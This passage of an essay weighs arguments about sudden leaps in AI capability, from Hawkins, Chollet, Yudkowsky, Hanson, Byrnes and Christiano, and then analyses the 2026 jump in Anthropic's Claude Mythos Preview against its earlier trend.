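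Hawkins concludes that machines cannot suddenly know much more than people do, but that is a stronger claim than his argument supports. The astronomers' data is now on disk, and a machine can read it without repeating the observations. He also points out that machines, unlike people, can be copied. He imagines a school for robots that will build a settlement on Mars. The first robot might take years to train, but its owners could transfer what it had learned to a dozen others by the next day. Only the first robot would need the long training, so to an outsider the arrival of the others might look quite sudden.

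Hawkins adds that no machine could surpass people at everything, because the world keeps changing and somebody will always be first to learn about a new discovery. This is a good argument against a machine that knows everything, but a leap in a single field, such as AI research, could still matter a great deal.

### No brain in a jar

In a 2017 essay, François Chollet, who created the deep-learning library Keras, objected to the idea of an intelligence explosion. He argued that its supporters treat intelligence as something inside a single brain that can grow regardless of its surroundings. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive a few days, he wrote, because it comes prepared for hands and a moving head. Children who grow up outside human society never acquire normal human abilities. In Chollet's view, much of what we call a person's intelligence lies in their body, environment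 and culture.

Chollet has since made this point in terms of bottlenecks. In AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepts that a system can improve itself, but says that when one part gets better, another starts to hold the system back. In the ten-step job, once AI does nine steps instantly, speeding up those nine gains nothing, because a person still needs an hour for the last one. In AI Podcast's *Many People are Einstein but in the Patent Clerk Days*, he says the explosion argument depends on an unstated definition of intelligence.

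Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered the essay in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). Chollet had used the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that no intelligence is truly general. Yudkowsky replied with two ways of predicting coin flips. A specialist always gives heads a 73 per cent chance, which is perfect for one particular coin. Laplace's rule of succession starts with no opinion. After *M* heads and *N* tails, it puts the chance of heads at:

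(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

If a coin has landed heads 146 times in 200 flips, the rule gives 147/202, or 72.8 per cent, almost the same as the specialist. If it has landed heads only 14 times, the rule gives 7.4 per cent, while the specialist still gives 73 per cent. The general method is almost as accurate as the specialist on the specialist's coin and far more accurate on other coins. The example supports general methods, but they still have to gather data, and that affects how quickly a system could improve.

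Yudkowsky argues that evolution had no reason to make children able to develop without culture, because they always grew up among other people. Human brains could evolve to depend on culture, just as the visual part of the brain evolved to depend on light reaching the eyes. A child's need for culture therefore doesn't show that every possible mind needs it. Engineers build machines with wheels and steel frames, though evolution never produced wheels or steel bones.

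Another, simpler reply to Chollet is that a language model pretrained on trillions of tokens has received an enormous amount of human culture, even if it has never had a body. His argument counts against an isolated machine that reasons its way to superiority, which nobody is building.

But culture can supply only what somebody has already discovered. The online essay *Limits to Learning* describes Arctic expeditions whose members starved because they didn't know how to hunt or dress as the local Inuit did, and Europeans who used Roman numerals for over a thousand years before adopting a better system from abroad. Finding something new takes many attempts, most of which fail. The essay connects this to scaling laws, where model size stands for thinking and data for observation. With the 2024 constants, an infinitely large model trained on Chinchilla's 1.4 trillion tokens would still have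 a loss of 1.892, compared with Chinchilla's 1.974. Kim and colleagues found that better methods can extract more from the same text, so this limit is less strict than the essay implies.

### Hanson, Yudkowsky and the game of Go

Yudkowsky and the economist Robin Hanson had the longest argument about sudden leaps, which began in 2008 on a blog they shared. They argued about "foom", the idea that an AI could improve itself very quickly and leave everyone else behind. The book of their posts also contains the transcript of a debate they held in person in 2011.

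Hanson thinks ability accumulates from many separate pieces of knowledge and technique. He believes that most innovation comes from practice, in small gains, and that a single idea rarely changes everything. He praised Cyc in 2008 because its founder believed that machines learned slowly mainly because they lacked knowledge. If Hanson is right, no team can get far ahead alone, because it would have to reproduce what thousands of other people have worked out.

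Yudkowsky thought AlphaGo Zero counted heavily in favour of sudden leaps. In MIRI's *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate* (2017), he points out that one laboratory had pulled far ahead with a simple design, without relying on a market of specialised components. If others couldn't copy it, he wrote, that was because of Google's special chips or DeepMind's expertise in applying known ideas. The program had also passed centuries of accumulated human skill in days, which suggested to him that human skill is not a very high bar. It did so without redesigning itself, so fast gains may not require self-improvement.

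Hanson replied that one capable system built around a simple tool is little evidence of what broad ability requires. He argued that the complexity of the human brain, the broadest system we have, is much better evidence. *Limits to Learning* gives another reason for caution, which is that data is rarely easy to get outside games. AlphaGo Zero had practically unlimited data from self-play, so only the size of its network and the amount of computation limited it.

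Language models now provide the broader evidence that Hanson asked for, and it supports Yudkowsky on design and Hanson on knowledge. The code that trains them is short, so breadth did not require a complicated design. Yudkowsky has said he was surprised by how little complexity it took. But the models' knowledge came from billions of web pages written by millions of people, much as Hanson would expect, although a learning algorithm collected it rather than engineers like Cyc's. If models learn thousands of separate skills, as Michaud and colleagues suppose, their ability consists of many pieces even though a single procedure acquires them all.

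More surprisingly, Yudkowsky also concluded that if scaling alone can bring models to human level and somewhat beyond before they start improving themselves, the world might spend some time with systems that are very capable but not yet superintelligent.

### One learner for every subject

A weak point in Hanson's picture is that a better learning algorithm could improve the learning of every piece at once. Davidson uses this point in Forethought's essay on data bottlenecks. A network trained on chess is poor at Go, but the same algorithm can train a network to play Go, as DeepMind showed with AlphaZero. Researchers developed the transformer for text, and it also works for images, sounds and controlling agents. Humans evolved their ability to learn as hunters on the savanna, and they can now use it to learn string theory.

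The one-weight model shows the difference on a small scale. After training on the example in which 2 should give 6, its weight was 2.98. If the task changes so that 2 should give 10, the model still answers 5.96. The same line of code, run for three more steps, moves the weight to 4.60, then 4.92, then 4.98. The training procedure works as well as before, even though the weight it first found is of little use for the new task.

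Davidson expects that if AI found a much more efficient learning algorithm inside a data centre, the algorithm would probably work on ordinary jobs too. Some people doubt this because a method that succeeds on simulated tasks may fail on real ones. Davidson answers that AI research is a real task, so the system could test its ideas on that before anybody used them elsewhere.

His examples are all successes, though, and each depends on particular conditions. AlphaZero's algorithm needs exact rules and a perfect simulator, so it carries over to other board games much more easily than to medicine. Architectures also suit some tasks better than others, and the compressed genome that Shuvaev and colleagues evolved on digits did not help a network learn to recognize clothes. People are the best example of learners who can apply their abilities widely, but a string theorist has spent twenty years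 in education. A better algorithm would shorten the learning in every field but would not eliminate it.

### A breakthrough with little warning

Steven Byrnes, who studies how brain-like AI might work, argued in 2025 that an algorithm for it could appear with little warning. He starts from roughly the same picture of the brain as Hawkins, in which one kind of learning system, repeated across the cortex, seems to handle vision, movement, language and engineering. Evolution cannot have prepared people specifically to design rockets, so he reasons that the system must work by fairly simple, general principles that someone could discover.

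Byrnes thinks today's language models do not use that algorithm, so their steady progress is a poor guide to what would happen once researchers discovered it. A brain-like program that still lacked some of its parts might do worse than existing models and attract little money or attention. Once researchers had the last parts, it might need very little further work, and far fewer chips than leading models use, to surpass human ability.

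The small size of the genome offers some support, since the genome has room for a general way of learning but not for everything an educated person knows. But a small mechanism can still be hard to understand. Byrnes has conceded this about the brain's columns, groups of roughly a hundred neurons that may each run the same algorithm. Mathematicians took decades to analyse the behaviour of some computer programs with only five internal states.

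The claim is hard to test because it predicts that the world will look normal until shortly before the breakthrough. The lack of visible progress towards brain-like AI is therefore not evidence for or against it, since the world would look the same if no such algorithm existed or if it were still fifty years away. Byrnes's claim would be more credible if developers found a method that learned from a hundredth of the usual data and had shown no advantage in earlier small experiments. The savings in training text described so far, however, came mostly from combining techniques that each helped a little.

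Hawkins would add that a brain-like machine needs something like a childhood. The eager fifteen-year-old Ilya Sutskever describes would also start out with no profession. How reassuring this is depends on how quickly the machine could learn. If it could learn from recordings and simulations at a hundred times human speed, it would get through eighteen years of learning in about 66 days.

### Fast but continuous

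Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, expects enormous change without a sudden break. He reasons that before anyone builds an AI that transforms the economy, somebody will probably build a slightly worse one that is already changing the economy a good deal. In 2018 he proposed testing this view by whether world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Doubling in four years takes growth of about 19 per cent a year, whereas at the more familiar rate of 3 per cent it takes about 23 years. People on Christiano's side of the debate often call his scenario a "slow" takeoff, but the world economy would be growing faster than it ever has.

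Competition is central to his argument. When a technology is worth a lot of money, many companies look for improvements, and they tend to find the easy ones before enough accumulate to allow a large jump. Such jumps are more likely in neglected fields, where one well-funded team can make many improvements at once.

Yudkowsky thinks AlphaGo should have surprised anyone who held this view. Christiano replies that few people had invested much in computer Go before DeepMind did, so a jump there is weak evidence about industries with fierce competition. Forecasts give some evidence of how surprising AlphaGo's win over Lee Sedol was. The day before the match, the forecasting site Good Judgment Open gave AlphaGo a 65 per cent chance of winning, and Metaculus gave it 64. Both forecasts had been fairly stable for weeks. But DeepMind had already announced that the program had beaten a professional,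 and that may have been the bigger surprise.

Christiano and Byrnes could therefore both be right about how technology usually develops and still disagree about whether the most important AI method is one that companies are already spending billions of dollars to improve or one that hardly anybody is working on. In the first case, rivals should stay fairly close together, and each model should be moderately better than the last. In the second, today's competition would do little to make progress gradual.

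### Does having to learn mean learning slowly?

Hawkins is right that thinking cannot replace observation. But many copies of a machine can observe at the same time and pool the results, as Cursor already does with its users' experience. How much that helps depends mostly on how long each attempt takes.

McCandlish and colleagues' formula for batches gives a rough idea, because one attempt each by a hundred copies makes a batch of a hundred. A hypothetical task might require at least 100 rounds of learning and at least 10,000 attempts. In each round, every copy makes one attempt, and then all the copies learn from the pooled results.

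| Copies | Rounds | Total attempts | Time if an attempt takes an hour | Time if an attempt takes a month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10,100 | 10,100 | 421 days | 842 years |
| 100 | 200 | 20,000 | 8 days | 17 years |
| 10,000 | 101 | 1,010,000 | 4 days | 8 years |

With a hundred copies, learning takes a fiftieth of the time. Increasing the number to 10,000 only halves that time and uses fifty times as many attempts. A learner that learned more from each attempt would need fewer rounds, but it would still have to wait for at least one result.

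Most arguments about sudden leaps greatly understate how much the last two columns differ. In mathematics, programming and Go, a machine can make an attempt and check it in seconds or hours, all inside the data centre. If many copies practise at once, learning might take only days. A machine can also quickly learn what people have already recorded, by reading it. Flying a helicopter falls in between. Hawkins allows that a machine could practise on a simulator, but somebody has to measure real helicopters to make the simulator accurate.

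Some knowledge takes time to gather, however many copies of an AI system are working on it. A planet in an orbit like the Earth's passes in front of its star once a year, so observing three dips in the star's light takes at least two years, even with a thousand telescopes. A trial of whether a drug prevents dementia may take a decade. Chip factories can run many experiments side by side, but each wafer takes weeks to pass through the plant.

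AI research is mostly at the fast end. Many of its experiments take hours or days, although the largest training runs take months, and a machine can do nearly all of the work on computers. The need to learn therefore slows progress least in the field where a sudden leap would matter most. It would slow the next steps much more, because an AI with superb research skills would still have to wait for clinical trials and construction. After a leap in ability, the effects could spread unevenly for years, quickly in software and slowly in medicine.

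This also makes AlphaGo Zero weaker evidence for or against a sudden leap. Its three days of training show that a system can learn very fast from nothing when each attempt takes little time and the rules determine who has won, but we can't infer from them how fast a system would learn in a field where each attempt takes a month and the results are open to dispute.

### The case of Claude Mythos Preview

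A real jump between models gives these arguments something to work on. Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026, two months after Claude Opus 4.6. On AECI, the company's index of ability, the score rose from about 153 to about 161. Anthropic compared the pace of progress before and after two possible turning points:

| Turning point | Points a year before | Points a year after | Speed-up |
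|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5 | 15.5 | 28.8 | 1.86 times |
| Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.28 times |

The claim that Anthropic made more than eight months of progress in two comes from an estimate that progress ran at 4.28 times the old pace for two months, which equals 8.6 months of ordinary progress. But that estimate depends almost entirely on Mythos, the only model after the later turning point. At the old pace, the 8-point rise would have taken about six months.

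Nine days later, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7, which scored 1.0 point above the trend of the earlier models, within the margin of error. Mythos had scored 5.8 points above that trend. The trend rises 13.6 points a year, so Mythos was about five months ahead of it and Opus 4.7 was less than one month ahead.

Opus 4.7 was a cheaper model that Anthropic must have developed largely at the same time as Mythos, so it couldn't have benefited much from any research that Mythos sped up. It therefore doesn't show that the leap lasted only nine days. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, notes that Mythos cost about five times as much to use, which suggests that it was about five times as large. An unusually big training run would explain why Mythos rose above the trend while a smaller model stayed on it. It would also bring forward progress that Anthropic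 would otherwise have made later, and the company could not keep making its models five times as large every few months.

Todd considers other explanations, including that Mythos may have been a fluke or that Anthropic may have been catching up with other companies. When outsiders converted Mythos's score to Epoch AI's index, which includes other companies' models, it was roughly on the industry's trend. The two results don't conflict, because the conversion used Anthropic's own figures. Mythos could be a large step for Anthropic and an ordinary one for the industry, which is what Christiano and Hanson would expect in a competitive field.

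Another possibility is that models were learning general skills, such as planning and correcting their own mistakes, that carry over from weeks-long tasks to months-long ones. Progress on long tasks would then keep accelerating. A reader objected that a junior programmer who handles a two-week task well may not be able to lead a project that lasts years.

The last explanation is that AI was already speeding up the research. Anthropic's staff estimated that Mythos made them about four times as productive. Todd doubts that figure, since an earlier METR study found that programmers greatly overestimate how much AI helps them. He prefers an estimate of 1.6 times by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Because research also needs computation, a gain of that size would speed up overall progress only about 1.2 times. While developing Mythos, Anthropic's researchers had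 at best Opus 4.6, which helped less than Mythos. Todd thinks a fluke or a larger training run is a more likely explanation.

Later evidence partly revises that judgement. METR's central estimate from the autumn, which included newer models, was a speed-up of 1.9 times. That is almost the same as Anthropic's calculation with Opus 4.5 as the turning point, and less than half the higher figure. So Mythos does seem to be part of a faster trend, but a much less steep one than first appeared. METR also attributed more of the speed-up to AI than Todd had.

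We can't tell from this whether any ability appeared abruptly while Mythos was training, because that would take checkpoints, which Anthropic has not published. The model's effects on the world followed a different pattern from its abilities. Its skill at hacking alarmed many people, and Anthropic decided against a general release, so most people could not use it. Even on the highest estimate, the model was less than seven months ahead of the old schedule.
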